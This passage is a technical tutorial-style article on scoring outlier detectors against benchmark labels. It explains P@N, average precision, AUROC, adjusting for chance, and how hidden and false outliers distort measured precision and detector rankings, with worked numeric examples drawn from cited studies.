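# Evaluating outlier detectors when the benchmark labels are unreliable

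## How outlier detectors are scored against labels

Outlier detection, also called anomaly detection, means finding the items in a collection that do not belong with the rest, such as a cracked bottle on a production line, a fraudulent payment, or a chest X-ray with a shadow on the lung. A detector is a program that gives each item an outlier score, a number that is higher the more unusual the item looks. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are datasets where every item is already labeled "outlier" or "clean".

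A benchmark might contain 1,000 images, 50 of them labelled outliers. A detector scores all 1,000, and a researcher sorts them from highest score to lowest. If 35 of the top 50 images carry the outlier label, the detector's precision at 50 (P@50) is 35/50, or 0.70. The other 15 count against the detector because they are labelled "clean", whatever they actually show. *Kernel Outlier Detection* (Dağıdır, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2025) reports comparisons of this kind on sets of 1,000 images with outlier shares of 5%, 10% and 20%.

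### From scores to a ranking

Outlier detectors compute their scores in very different ways. Campos, Zimek and colleagues (2016), in *On the evaluation of unsupervised outlier detection*, compared twelve that use an item's nearest neighbours. The simplest scores an item by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k set by the user, so an item in an empty region of the data gets a high score. For medical images, a common method trains a neural network to compress and rebuild clean images, then uses the rebuilding error on a new image as its score. This works if a network trained only on healthy lungs reproduces a diseased lung badly. But such networks can rebuild some lesions that were not in their training data, as Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MedIAnomaly*, a comparison of thirty detectors on seven medical datasets.

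Outlier detectors don't score items on a common scale. Zimek's (2016) lecture slides, *On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, show two rankings of 615 items. One detector's scores range from 0.000 to 0.996, and the other's from 0.171 to 56.069. Comparisons therefore tend to use only the order of the items. This also avoids the need for a cutoff above which an item counts as an outlier. Dağıdır and colleagues point out that many detectors come without one, and that a cutoff the researcher made up could bias the comparison.

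Outlier detectors are usually scored in one of two settings. In the first, the detector ranks the items in a single unlabelled dataset that contains outliers. In the second, it trains on items that somebody has judged to be clean, then ranks a separate test set containing both clean items and outliers. Papers call both settings "unsupervised". In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, a study of factory inspection, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) object to using that term for the second setting, because somebody has to select the clean images. They call it "one-class" and keep "unsupervised" for detectors that use no label information, which are rare for images and usually perform worse.

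Papers differ on whether detectors are normally trained on data without outliers. In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), who tested 30 detectors on 57 datasets, mostly tables of numbers, write that anomaly detection usually does not assume outlier-free training data. Cai and colleagues, writing about medical images, describe training on normal images alone as the general practice. The difference matters when labels may be wrong, because this one-class setting uses labels both to pick the training items and to score the test.

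### Where the labels come from

Many benchmarks take their labels from data that other people collected for other purposes, usually to train classifiers. Often nobody has looked at each item and decided whether it was an outlier.

Researchers often build a test set from a dataset already sorted into classes. They keep all of one or more classes as the clean items and only a few items from another class as the outliers. Campos and colleagues, for example, use a breast cancer dataset of 367 cases in which the malignant cases were cut down to 10. Dağıdır and colleagues use images of handwritten digits or clothing, keeping one class as clean and drawing the outliers at random from the other nine. Han and colleagues do much the same with their image data and limit the outliers to 5% of the total. Researchers keep the outliers rare because a plentiful outlier class would form its own cluster, which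 ordinary clustering methods could find.

Whoever builds the benchmark chooses which class supplies the outliers and in what proportion, and Campos and colleagues warn that these choices can change the results substantially. They also repeat each random draw ten times because the draws differ so much. PenDigits, a set of handwritten digits, had already appeared in one version with 20 examples of the digit 4 as its outliers and in another with the digit 0, reduced to 10%, so two papers could both report results on PenDigits after running different tests.

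Factories turn out few defective parts and seldom share pictures of them, so the makers of industrial benchmarks often damage objects themselves and photograph the result. MVTec AD, a widely used benchmark, covers ten kinds of object and five textures, with defects such as scratches and dents that its makers produced by hand. *Learning to Detect Multi-class Anomalies with Just One Normal Image Prompt* (2025) reports that it has 3,629 normal images for training, and 1,258 anomalous and 467 normal ones for testing. Its outlier labels are more reliable than those based on borrowed class names, because whoever made a scratch knows it is there. Its normal labels are less certain, because an object that nobody damaged may still have a flaw.

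Deliberately made defects also tend to be less varied and easier to detect than real ones. Baitieva and colleagues observe that most recent datasets contain only four or five types of defect, while a production line may have more than twenty, and that detectors scoring nearly perfectly on MVTec AD do much worse on production images. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor after scores on the older benchmarks had begun to saturate. The company MVTec publishes the labels for one part of the test images and keeps the rest private on an evaluation server, which makes it harder to tune a detector to the test but also prevents outsiders from checking the private labels for mistakes.

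Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an image belongs to none of the classes that a classifier was trained on. The outliers often come from a second dataset, so nobody has to label images by hand. For example, a classifier can be trained on the MNIST digits and tested on a mix of digits and letters, with the digits counted as in-distribution (ID) and the letters as OOD. But an image from the second dataset may fit one of the classes, as a capital I can pass for a 1, and the two datasets may differ in ways unrelated to their subject. Cai and colleagues found a difference like this between the normal and abnormal images of a single medical dataset, Hyper-Kvasir. The normal images all had a green thumbnail in the lower left corner, while most abnormal ones had a black thumbnail or none. A plain reconstruction network scored almost perfectly on this dataset.

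In the last kind of benchmark, patients with a diagnosis are the outliers and everyone else is clean. The same source can yield quite different tests. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released 26,684 chest X-rays for a pneumonia challenge, each labeled normal, lung opacity, or neither. Cai and colleagues leave out the third group and test on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 with opacity. Bao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BMAD*, another collection of medical benchmarks, count every image not labeled normal as an outlier. *MADJEPA* (2026), which still uses the BMAD splits, lists 781 normal and 16,413 abnormal X-rays in that test set, so the outliers outnumber the clean items by 21 to 1. Cai and colleagues' version is also still in use, for instance in *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (2026).

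The supplement to the published version of the benchmark, *BMAD* (2024), explains that the liver training images come from one dataset and the liver test images from another, a set of scans for studying liver tumours. BMAD's makers kept tumour-free slices from the tumour dataset out of the training set because they had noticed that tumours change the shape of the surrounding liver. Yet the slices labelled clean in the test set come from that same dataset. By the makers' own reasoning, some of them may show the effects of a tumour just outside the picture.

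### The three common measures

P@N is the measure in the opening example:

P@N = (number of labelled outliers among the N highest-scored items) / N

Researchers usually set N to the number of labelled outliers, which makes the number of misses equal the number of false alarms. In the example, 15 outliers rank below the top 50, so 15 items labelled clean rank within it. P@N is easy to explain to anyone who will inspect only the top of the list, but it depends on a single cutoff. Campos and colleagues illustrate this problem with 10 outliers among a million clean items. A detector that places all ten at ranks 11 to 20 is excellent by any ordinary standard, but its P@10 is 0 and its P@20 is 0.5.

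Average precision (AP) avoids the single cutoff by computing the precision at the rank of every labelled outlier and taking the mean:

AP = (1 / number of labelled outliers) × sum of P@rank(o) over all labelled outliers o

Suppose a detector ranks ten items, and the three outliers among them are at ranks 1, 3 and 6. The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so AP, the mean of the three, is 0.72. In the million-item example, the precisions at the outliers' ranks run from 1/11 to 10/20, and AP is 0.33.

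AUROC takes its name from a curve, the receiver operating characteristic. For every possible cutoff, the curve plots the share of outliers above the cutoff against the share of clean items above it, and AUROC is the area underneath. It has a simpler reading as the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen clean item:

AUROC = mean, over all pairs of one labelled outlier and one labelled clean item, of: 1 if the outlier scores higher, ½ if they tie, 0 if it scores lower

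With outliers at ranks 1, 3 and 6 of ten, there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of an outlier and a clean item. The detector orders 17 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.81. In the million-item example, each outlier has only ten clean items above it, so the AUROC is 0.99999. The scores so far for that same ranking are 0, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.99999.

A detector's score on one measure also doesn't determine its score on another. In the opening example, P@50 is 0.70, but the 15 missing outliers could rank anywhere below the top 50. AUROC can be as high as 0.995 if they rank directly below the top 50, and as low as 0.69 if they rank at the bottom of the list.

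Measures also rank detectors differently in real comparisons. Baitieva and colleagues add a measure from industry: the share of good parts that a detector passes when it misses no more than 2% of the bad ones. On VAD, a dataset of real production defects, the detector PatchCore had the best AUROC, 88.0%, but passed only 16.5% of the good parts. MSFlow had an AUROC of 84.4% but passed 26.6%, so a factory would probably prefer it.

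### Adjusting for chance

A P@N of 0.70 is impressive when 5% of the items are outliers and worthless when 70% are. The yardstick is the base rate, the share of all items that are outliers, because a random ranking will on average achieve exactly that precision at any N. Campos and colleagues propose to rescale the measure so that a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

Adjusted P@n = (P@n − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

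The formula holds when n is at most the number of outliers. For a larger n, even a perfect ranking must include some clean items, so the 1 in the denominator is replaced by the best possible precision, which is the number of outliers divided by n. The same formula adjusts AP, with the 1 unchanged. The base rate is only approximately the chance value for AP, but the difference is small in large sets. AUROC needs no adjustment because a random ranking gets about 0.5 at any base rate.

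In the opening example, the adjustment only lowers P@N from 0.70 to (0.70 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.68. It changes the score much more on some of the datasets that Campos and colleagues have put online. Their Parkinson's dataset has 147 outliers among 195 people. Only 48 people are inliers, so even the worst possible ranking puts 99 outliers in the top 147, for a P@N of 0.67. PenDigits has only 20 outliers among 9,868 items. A detector that finds 118 of the 147 Parkinson's outliers has a P@N of 0.80, and one that finds 4 of the 20 PenDigits outliers has a P@N of 0.20, but after adjustment both score 0.20.

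Campos and colleagues note that the adjustment doesn't change the order of two detectors on the same dataset, so it isn't needed for a purely relative comparison. It helps when a score has to be interpreted on its own, and it is necessary when comparing scores across datasets with different shares of outliers. For example, a random ranking would get an AP of about 0.5 on one version of the RSNA chest X-rays and 0.95 on the other.

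It is worth counting the labels before applying the formula, because published descriptions of a dataset can disagree. The BMAD supplement describes the 3,715 brain scan slices in one of its test sets as half normal and half anomalous, but *MADJEPA* lists 640 normal and 3,075 anomalous slices for the same set, a base rate of 0.83. The adjusted score is also still sensitive to n. In the million-item example, adjusted P@10 is slightly below 0 and adjusted P@20 is exactly 1.

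### Two ways for a label to be wrong

Every formula above takes the labels as given. If the truth can differ from the label, there are four kinds of item:

| | Labelled outlier | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly an outlier** | correct label | hidden outlier |
| **Truly clean** | false outlier | correct label |

A hidden outlier is a real outlier that is labeled normal, and a false outlier is a normal item that is labeled an outlier. Both terms describe errors in the labels, not in the detector's output. A "false positive", in the usual sense, is an item that the detector flags but that is labeled normal. If that item is a hidden outlier, the detector was right to flag it.

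The literature has no standard terms for the two errors, and "contamination" is especially ambiguous. Here it means outliers in data that people assume to be clean. Dağıdır and colleagues use it for the share of known outliers they deliberately mix into a test set. Han and colleagues use it both for outliers among unlabelled items and for labels flipped in either direction.

Both kinds of error probably occur in ordinary benchmarks. Dağıdır and colleagues noticed that some of their supposedly clean images looked very strange and that some detectors flagged them, while some supposed outliers could have passed for members of the main class. They raise similar doubts about medical data, where a healthy group may include people who are unusual in some other way and where diagnoses may be wrong. Whether a strange image is mislabelled depends on what the benchmark is meant to detect. If the clean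 class is "pictures of a 7", a badly written 7 is still clean, and a detector that ranks it first has made a mistake. The same picture is a hidden outlier if the benchmark is meant to catch bad handwriting.

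## Deciding what an outlier label should record

Anyone looking for wrong labels first needs a written definition of the labels. Otherwise, two careful reviewers can disagree about an item such as the badly written 7 without either making a mistake.

### Two definitions of an outlier

Campos and colleagues start from D. M. Hawkins's 1980 definition of an outlier as an observation that differs enough from the others to arouse suspicion that it was "generated by a different mechanism". Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, quote Grubbs's 1969 definition, in which an outlier "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". Hawkins treats the odd appearance as evidence of a different origin, while Grubbs's definition requires only the odd appearance.

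The two definitions agree when a different origin leaves a visible mark, such as a crack in a bottle, and disagree when it doesn't. A class label such as "has diabetes" or "picture of a dog" records where an item came from, but most detectors only measure how far the item lies from the others or how sparse the data is around it. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes the usual approach as choosing a region that holds most of the probability, for instance 95%, and treating everything outside it as irregular. By that rule, about 5% of items are outliers in any dataset, including one in which nothing has gone wrong.

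Even a single source can be inconsistent about what counts as an outlier. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines an outlier as an item that belongs to an unfamiliar class or has an unfamiliar style, so a cartoon cat among photographs of cats would be one. But its recipe for turning the MNIST digits into a benchmark treats every member of the chosen class as clean, however oddly it is written. A detector that followed the survey's definition would therefore lose points for flagging oddly written digits in that class.

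Medical data show how much the two definitions can differ. LMU Munich's *Pima (35% of outliers)* gives results for 768 people with eight measurements each, where the 268 people with diabetes are labelled as outliers. The detector that uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour had a P@N of 0.56 at its best neighbourhood size, so 151 of the 268 highest-scored people had diabetes and 117 did not. The other 117 people with diabetes had less unusual measurements and scored lower. The best of the twelve detectors reached only 0.60. A person can have diabetes and unremarkable measurements, so these results are not evidence of wrong diagnoses, though some of the diagnoses may be wrong.

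The Vertebral dataset in ODDS, an online collection of outlier datasets, labels healthy people as the outliers. It describes each person by six measurements of the pelvis and lower spine. According to ODDS, the inliers are 210 patients with an abnormal spine, and the outliers are 30 healthy people drawn from 100. A detector that gives its highest scores to the most abnormal spines will do badly on this dataset even if every diagnosis is correct.

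One safeguard is to check that the measurements can predict the label at least modestly well. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 2,446 tabular datasets, includes a real dataset only if a classifier trained on its labels could separate outliers from clean items with an AUROC of at least 0.60. This removes datasets whose labels are unrelated to the measurements. It doesn't guarantee that the outliers look unusual, because a classifier trained on the labels can learn a difference that an unsupervised detector has no basis for flagging. Supervised methods did in fact perform far better than unsupervised ones on the *MacrOData* benchmarks.

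### When the detector and the label disagree

A detector may give a high score to an item labelled clean, or a low score to one labelled an outlier. These disagreements have four common explanations, which call for different treatment of the label.

An item may look strange and still be clean. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that adding noise to a photograph or turning it into a cartoon changes its appearance but not its class. In a 2024 student challenge on finding abnormal vertebrae, whose instructions ecosyste.ms reproduces, the organisers artificially distorted some vertebrae and counted only those as outliers. They warned that the data might also contain natural fractures, which participants were not supposed to find. A naturally fractured vertebra is therefore clean in this challenge and should keep that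 label, although a hospital would want it flagged.

The item may also be an outlier that looks normal, at least to the detector. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats. Any person could see that those labels were right, but an outlier in medical data may look normal to people too. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, describe a pulse recording with one slightly odd beat. They could confidently label it an outlier because an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time showed an abnormal heartbeat there and nowhere else. Again, the labels should stay.

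The third possibility is that the label is plainly wrong. A photograph of a visibly cracked bottle filed with the good bottles would be a hidden outlier, as would a patient whose biopsy found cancer but whom a clerk entered as healthy. Reviewers should correct such labels and record the change. Wu and Keogh found apparent errors of this kind in recordings that many papers used as benchmarks. In one series from Yahoo, the signal drops sharply at two points in almost the same way, but only one drop is labeled an outlier. The two labels contradict each other if an outlier is whatever looks unlike the rest, but they could both be right if it is whatever has a different cause. Wu and Keogh concede that the labelers may have had unpublished information.

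Finally, informed people may disagree about what counts as an outlier. One factory inspector might reject a part for a faint scuff that another would accept. LMU Munich's *Cardiotocography (20% of outliers version#10)* describes a medical dataset with three classes (normal, suspect and pathological). Whoever turned it into an outlier benchmark counted the suspect cases as outliers, so the doubtful cases became outliers by definition. Wu and Keogh discuss a dataset of taxi demand in New York. Its labels mark five events as outliers, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven more that seemed to deserve the label equally, including Independence Day and a protest march. A detector that found only those seven would score zero. Checking cannot settle labels like these until somebody decides which events should count, so they need a category of their own.

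### When a held-out class resembles the clean ones

If outliers can look normal, a benchmark built from classes may fail even when every label is correct. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens in three image collections with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and Imagenette (larger photographs). They held out each class in turn as the outliers, fitted three standard detectors to unlabelled images from the other nine, and computed the AUROC for each detector. The detectors used either the raw pixels or a compressed code from a neural network trained only on those nine classes.

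An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector typically scored the held-out class as more normal than the clean images. This can happen because the nine classes that make up the normal set are very varied together. If the held-out class resembles many of the clean images, its members get lower outlier scores than clean images with an odd background or pose.

Ascárate and colleagues propose a check that requires no training of a detector. For each image, find its k nearest neighbours and count how many belong to a different class:

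leakage of an image = (neighbours with a different class label) / k

If seven of an image's ten nearest neighbours belong to other classes, its leakage is 0.7. The dataset's leakage is the mean leakage of its images. With ten classes of equal size, random neighbours would give a leakage of about 0.9.

The results below are averages over the three detectors. "Inverted" is the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 0.5, and "near chance" is the share within 0.05 of 0.5.

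| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | Inverted | Near chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | compressed code | 0.23 | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | compressed code | 0.79 | 50% | 3% |
| Imagenette | pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% |
| Imagenette | compressed code | 0.84 | 50% | 33% |

Reversing the scores would correct an inverted result for some held-out classes and ruin the results for others. On CIFAR-10 the classes split about evenly between the two directions. A user doesn't know in advance what kind of outlier will turn up, so they can't know which direction to use. Ascárate and colleagues make the same point about stronger detectors, arguing that one that gets above 0.5 on a particular split may rely on a quirk of that split rather than detect what is unusual in general.

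The evidence that leakage is a warning sign is suggestive but limited. The study covers only six combinations of dataset and representation, which fall into two groups, one with low leakage and one with high. Leakage explains little within the low group, where the two versions of Fashion-MNIST have nearly the same leakage but very different shares of inverted results. The study also didn't test features from large pretrained networks, which might separate the classes better. Because leakage depends on the representation, anyone using the check should compute it on the features that the detectors will use.

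High leakage is also a reason not to use these detectors to find label errors. On CIFAR-10 pixels, a clean image with a high score is often just an unusual member of its class, and a held-out image with a low score is often correctly labelled but resembles the rest.

### Broad collections or specific scenarios

Because outliers vary, researchers usually test detectors on many datasets and average the results. Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) argue in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that these averages hide what a detector can and can't do. To show this, they wrote a deliberately crude detector called Quantiles. It checks each feature of an item separately to see whether its value is below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile of that feature in the training data. The item's score is the share of its features that fall outside this range.

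Quantiles had the second-best average rank on AUROC when compared with four established methods on the 57 datasets of ADBench. All five were trained on clean items only, with standard settings. Only DTE, a method based on diffusion models, did better, and the differences between Quantiles and the other methods were not statistically significant.

Yet Quantiles misses some obvious outliers. Suppose the clean items form a ring around the origin, and one outlier lies at the centre. Its coordinates are both 0, the middle of each feature's range. Neither value is extreme, so the outlier scores 0, while some clean items on the edge of the ring score higher.

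The success of such a rule suggests that many ADBench outliers have extreme values in individual features. Ding and colleagues show that one version of DTE ranks items in exactly the same order as their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours. They infer, relatedly, that ADBench mostly contains outliers that stand out across many features at once, like random noise. Both conclusions are indirect, because they are based on which detectors find the outliers.

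Röchner and colleagues propose grouping applications into scenarios. Two applications belong to the same scenario if they agree on every property that affects the choice of data, detector or measure. They list eight candidate properties, including the type of outlier, the share of outliers, the kind of data, the availability of labels and whether false alarms or misses matter more. The field of application is not on the list, so quality control in a medical database and the search for new objects in astronomy could share a scenario if both need to find varied, unknown outliers in a batch of similar unlabelled data. To limit the number of scenarios, Röchner and colleagues would define one only if it covers a minimum number of applications, and would consider merging scenarios in which detectors perform indistinguishably.

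Broad collections are also valuable because they give everyone a common point of comparison and make it harder to pick only the datasets on which a new method performs best. Having many scenarios, each with its own measure, could bring that problem back. Röchner and colleagues acknowledge these objections but reply that the scenario should determine the measure before anyone tests a method, and that researchers can still report the common measures alongside it.

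The number of datasets also matters, because failing to find a significant difference on 57 datasets doesn't show that the methods are equally good. On their 2,446 datasets, Ding and colleagues found that a pretrained model called OutFormer significantly outperformed all 13 other methods. But a hospital can't tell from an average over thousands of datasets which detector to use on its own patients, especially when the outliers are fraudsters in one dataset and a minority class in another. It seems best to report both the overall result and the results for groups of datasets whose labels mean the same thing. None of the eight properties covers how somebody decided that an item was an outlier, so benchmark makers would have to add this to the list, which Röchner and colleagues intend to be extended.

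### A written definition for one dataset

The right definition depends on the data. For OOD images, for instance, it might be that the picture contains no object from any of the known classes. The cardiotocography dataset makes a convenient example because it already has a middle category. A cardiotocogram records a baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions before birth, and the dataset summarises each recording in 21 measurements. A definition could read:

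- **Outlier:** a recording that the obstetricians reading it class as pathological, even if all 21 measurements are ordinary.
- **Clean:** a recording that they class as normal, even if some measurements are unusual.
- **Ambiguous:** a recording that they class as suspect, or on which they still disagree after discussing it.
- **Label error:** a label in the dataset that differs from the obstetricians' decision.
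- **Scoring:** remove the ambiguous recordings from the ranking before computing any measure, and set N to the number of remaining outliers. Then repeat the calculation twice, counting all ambiguous recordings first as clean and then as outliers.

If the detector trains on clean items only, the ambiguous recordings should stay out of the training set as well.

How a benchmark treats ambiguous recordings can noticeably change a detector's score. Suppose a test set has 50 outliers, 30 ambiguous recordings and 920 clean ones, and a detector's top 50 contains 30 outliers, 10 ambiguous recordings and 10 clean ones. Counting the ambiguous recordings as clean gives a P@N of 30/50, or 0.60. Removing them moves ten other recordings into the top 50, and if four of those are outliers, P@N rises to 34/50, or 0.68. Counting them as outliers raises N to 80. If the top 80 contains 36 outliers and 15 ambiguous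 recordings, P@N is 51/80, or 0.64, but the base rate has also risen from 5% to 8%, so this score needs adjusting for chance before it is compared with the others. If two detectors swap ranks between these versions, the benchmark's makers should report that the ranking depends on how they treat ambiguous recordings.

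## What wrong labels do to precision-at-N

P@N is calculated from the labels, so wrong labels change it even when the definition of an outlier is settled. The size of the change depends on how many labels are wrong, whether the errors are hidden outliers or false outliers, and whether they fall on items that a detector ranks highly.

### From true precision to measured precision

Let β, the rate of hidden outliers, be the share of true outliers that the benchmark marks as clean. Let α, the rate of false outliers, be the share of clean items that it marks as outliers. Suppose for now that the noise is class-conditional, meaning the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the item is truly an outlier, so an obvious outlier is as likely to be hidden as a subtle one.

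Take the N items with the highest scores, and let p be the share of them that are true outliers. The list contains pN true outliers, and on average a share 1 − β of those carry the outlier label. The remaining (1 − p)N items are clean, and a share α of those carry the outlier label by mistake. Adding the two counts and dividing by N gives:

expected measured P@N = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − α − β)p

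Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2017), in *Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, derived this formula for search engines, where a relevant result replaces an outlier and a cheap, error-prone judge supplies the labels. The formula allows precision to differ from rank to rank but assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits Rogan and Gladen (1978) with using the underlying relation to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test.

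The formula is a straight line. A list with no true outliers has an expected score of α, and a list of nothing but true outliers has an expected score of 1 − β. For two detectors with true precisions p₁ and p₂ at the same N, α cancels:

expected measured gap = (1 − α − β)(p₁ − p₂)

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, uses the same cancellation to compare two collections of molecules. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gives a matching result for the accuracy of two classifiers. If each label is right with probability q, independently of the classifiers' mistakes, an accuracy gap of ε shrinks to (2q − 1)ε on average.

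So the better detector stays ahead in expectation as long as α + β is below 1, meaning that a true outlier is more likely to carry the outlier label than a clean item is. Labels nearly always meet this condition, but programming mistakes can break it. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) reports that the released code for a benchmark on finding unusual graphs shuffled the test items a second time before reading their labels, so scores and labels no longer matched. Shuffled labels give a true outlier and a clean item the same chance of the outlier label, so α + β = 1 and every detector's expected P@N is the base rate. The benchmark used AUROC, which averaged 49.8% over 65 runs of one detector. With the labels realigned, the same scores gave AUROCs from 31% to 75%, depending on the dataset.

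Measured and true precision are equal when p = α/(α + β). Wrong labels lower the score when p is above this crossing point and raise it when p is below. Goldberg and colleagues simulated a search engine with a true precision of 0.40 and judges with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The crossing point is then 0.67, the expected measured precision is 0.48, and the measured value was too high in every run they describe. On outlier benchmarks, wrong labels usually lower the score. Clean items are so plentiful that α has to be small for the labels to be useful, and most detectors worth testing are well above the crossing point.

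### A thousand images with thirty wrong labels

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 images, 50 of them labelled outliers. Ten of those 50 are really clean, and 20 of the images labelled clean are outliers.

| | Labelled outlier | Labelled clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly an outlier** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **Truly clean** | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Here β is 20/60, or 0.33, and α is 10/940, or 0.011. These rates are easy to confuse with the error rates from an audit of the labels. β is a fraction of the true outliers and α is a fraction of the truly clean points, whereas an audit measures the fraction of each kind of label that is wrong. An audit of every label would find that 20% of the outlier labels and 2% of the clean labels are wrong. Overall, only 3% of the labels are wrong.

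A perfect detector ranks all 60 true outliers above all 940 clean images, so its top 50 are all outliers and its true P@50 is 1. Its measured P@50 depends on which ten outliers fall just below the cutoff. If all ten are hidden outliers, the top 50 contains the 40 correctly labelled ones and the score is 0.80. If all ten are correctly labelled, only 30 remain in the top 50 and the score is 0.60. When every order of the 60 is equally likely, having 3% of the labels wrong lowers the detector's average score from 1 to 0.67, which is 1 − β, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

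Wrong labels lower the expected scores of imperfect detectors in proportion to their true precision. A detector with a true precision of 0.90 has an expected score of 0.60, and one with 0.70 has an expected score of 0.47. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.13, so chance can more easily hide or reverse it. Adjusting for chance removes the constant α but not the shrinkage, and the perfect detector still averages only 0.65 after adjustment.

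A detector that reproduces the labels exactly, errors included, puts the 50 labelled outliers in its top 50, so its measured P@50 is 1.00. But ten of those images are clean, so its true precision is 0.80. It still outscores the perfect detector on this benchmark by at least 0.20. Only 40 of the labelled outliers are real, so no detector can score above 0.80 without placing clean images in its top 50. A researcher who didn't know about the errors would see the gap between 0.80 and 1.00 as room for improvement.

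### When the errors depend on the score

The label-copying detector breaks the assumption behind the formula because the label noise depends on its scores. It gives all the false outliers high scores and all the hidden outliers low ones. The formula still works if we replace α and β with the error rates within each detector's top N, but these rates differ between detectors and no longer cancel.

Items that appear in both top-50 lists add the same amount to both scores, so the difference between the scores comes only from the items the lists don't share. In its luckiest case, the perfect detector scores 0.80 and shares 40 images with the label-copying detector. Its other ten images are hidden outliers, while the copying detector's other ten are false outliers. All 20 of these images are labeled wrongly, so the measured difference is exactly the reverse of the true one.

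Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking in less extreme cases. Suppose detector A has 45 true outliers in its top 50, and 15 of them are mislabelled as inliers, the same one-third share as in the whole benchmark. Detector B has 40 true outliers in its top 50, and 8 of them are mislabelled. If neither top 50 contains an inlier labelled as an outlier, A scores 30/50, or 0.60, and B scores 32/50, or 0.64. B is the worse detector, but it scores higher because it misses more of the outliers that the labellers missed.

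Dorner and Hardt give the exact condition for two classifiers. Let B be the share of items that only the better classifier gets right and W the share that only the worse one gets right. Let q_B and q_W be the accuracy of the labels on those two sets of items. The better classifier stays ahead in expectation if and only if

(2q_B − 1)B > (2q_W − 1)W

Suppose the better classifier alone is right on B = 10% of items and the worse one alone is right on W = 6%, so the better classifier is four percentage points more accurate. If the labels are correct on 75% of the first set and 95% of the second, the better classifier gains a net 5.0 points on the first set and loses 5.4 on the second, so the worse classifier scores 0.4 points higher. When the true difference is smaller, a smaller gap in label accuracy is enough to reverse the ranking.

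An unsupervised detector can reproduce errors in the labels even though it doesn't use the labels. This is probably because the same outliers are hard for both the labeller and the detector to spot. A person who sorts photographs quickly will miss faint scratches, and so will a detector that responds mainly to large changes in brightness. Tuning is another cause, because a researcher who tries a hundred neighbourhood sizes and reports the one with the highest measured P@N will favour settings that happen to agree with the wrong labels.

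Most of the direct evidence that models reproduce label errors comes from supervised classification. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before and after people corrected some of its labels. On the images whose labels had changed, the ranking nearly reversed, with NASNet falling from 1st to 29th place and the much smaller ResNet-18 rising from 34th to 1st. Part of this reversal is to be expected, because a prediction that matches the wrong label cannot also match the corrected one. The paper's explanation is that large models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes, and that researchers have selected designs by their score on the uncorrected labels. More recently, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) tested reward models, which grade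 a language model's answers, and found one that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit had detected, against 38% for its peers. That model may have been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it.

Correcting labels changes model rankings substantially on some benchmarks and only slightly on others. The 34 classifiers kept almost the same order on the whole ImageNet set, where only about 3% of the images were corrected. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, rescored models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs selected because an earlier model had failed on them. About a third of the labels in that part were wrong, yet the top ten models moved by at most two places. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction for systems that turn questions into database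 queries. None of these studies used P@N or outlier detectors, so they don't show which outcome is more common in outlier detection.

Guo also found that label errors are concentrated where models and labels disagree. Among the images that all 66 supervised classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Class-conditional noise also produces this clustering, so it doesn't prove that the noise is score-dependent. In detector A's top 50, for example, 20 images are labelled clean, and 15 of them are hidden outliers. Label errors therefore make up 75% of A's apparent false alarms, compared with 3% of the whole benchmark. Yet the share of true outliers that are mislabelled is no higher in A's top 50 than in the benchmark overall. Whatever the type of noise, the labels that most need checking are those of images that count against a good detector.

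### Rare outliers

Even a low rate of false outliers can badly distort P@N when true outliers are rare. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 items, 50 of which are true outliers, with β = 0.2 and α = 0.01. The benchmark labels 40 of the true outliers correctly and labels the other ten as clean. It also labels 1% of the 9,950 clean items as outliers, which adds about 100. Only 40 of the roughly 140 labelled outliers are real.

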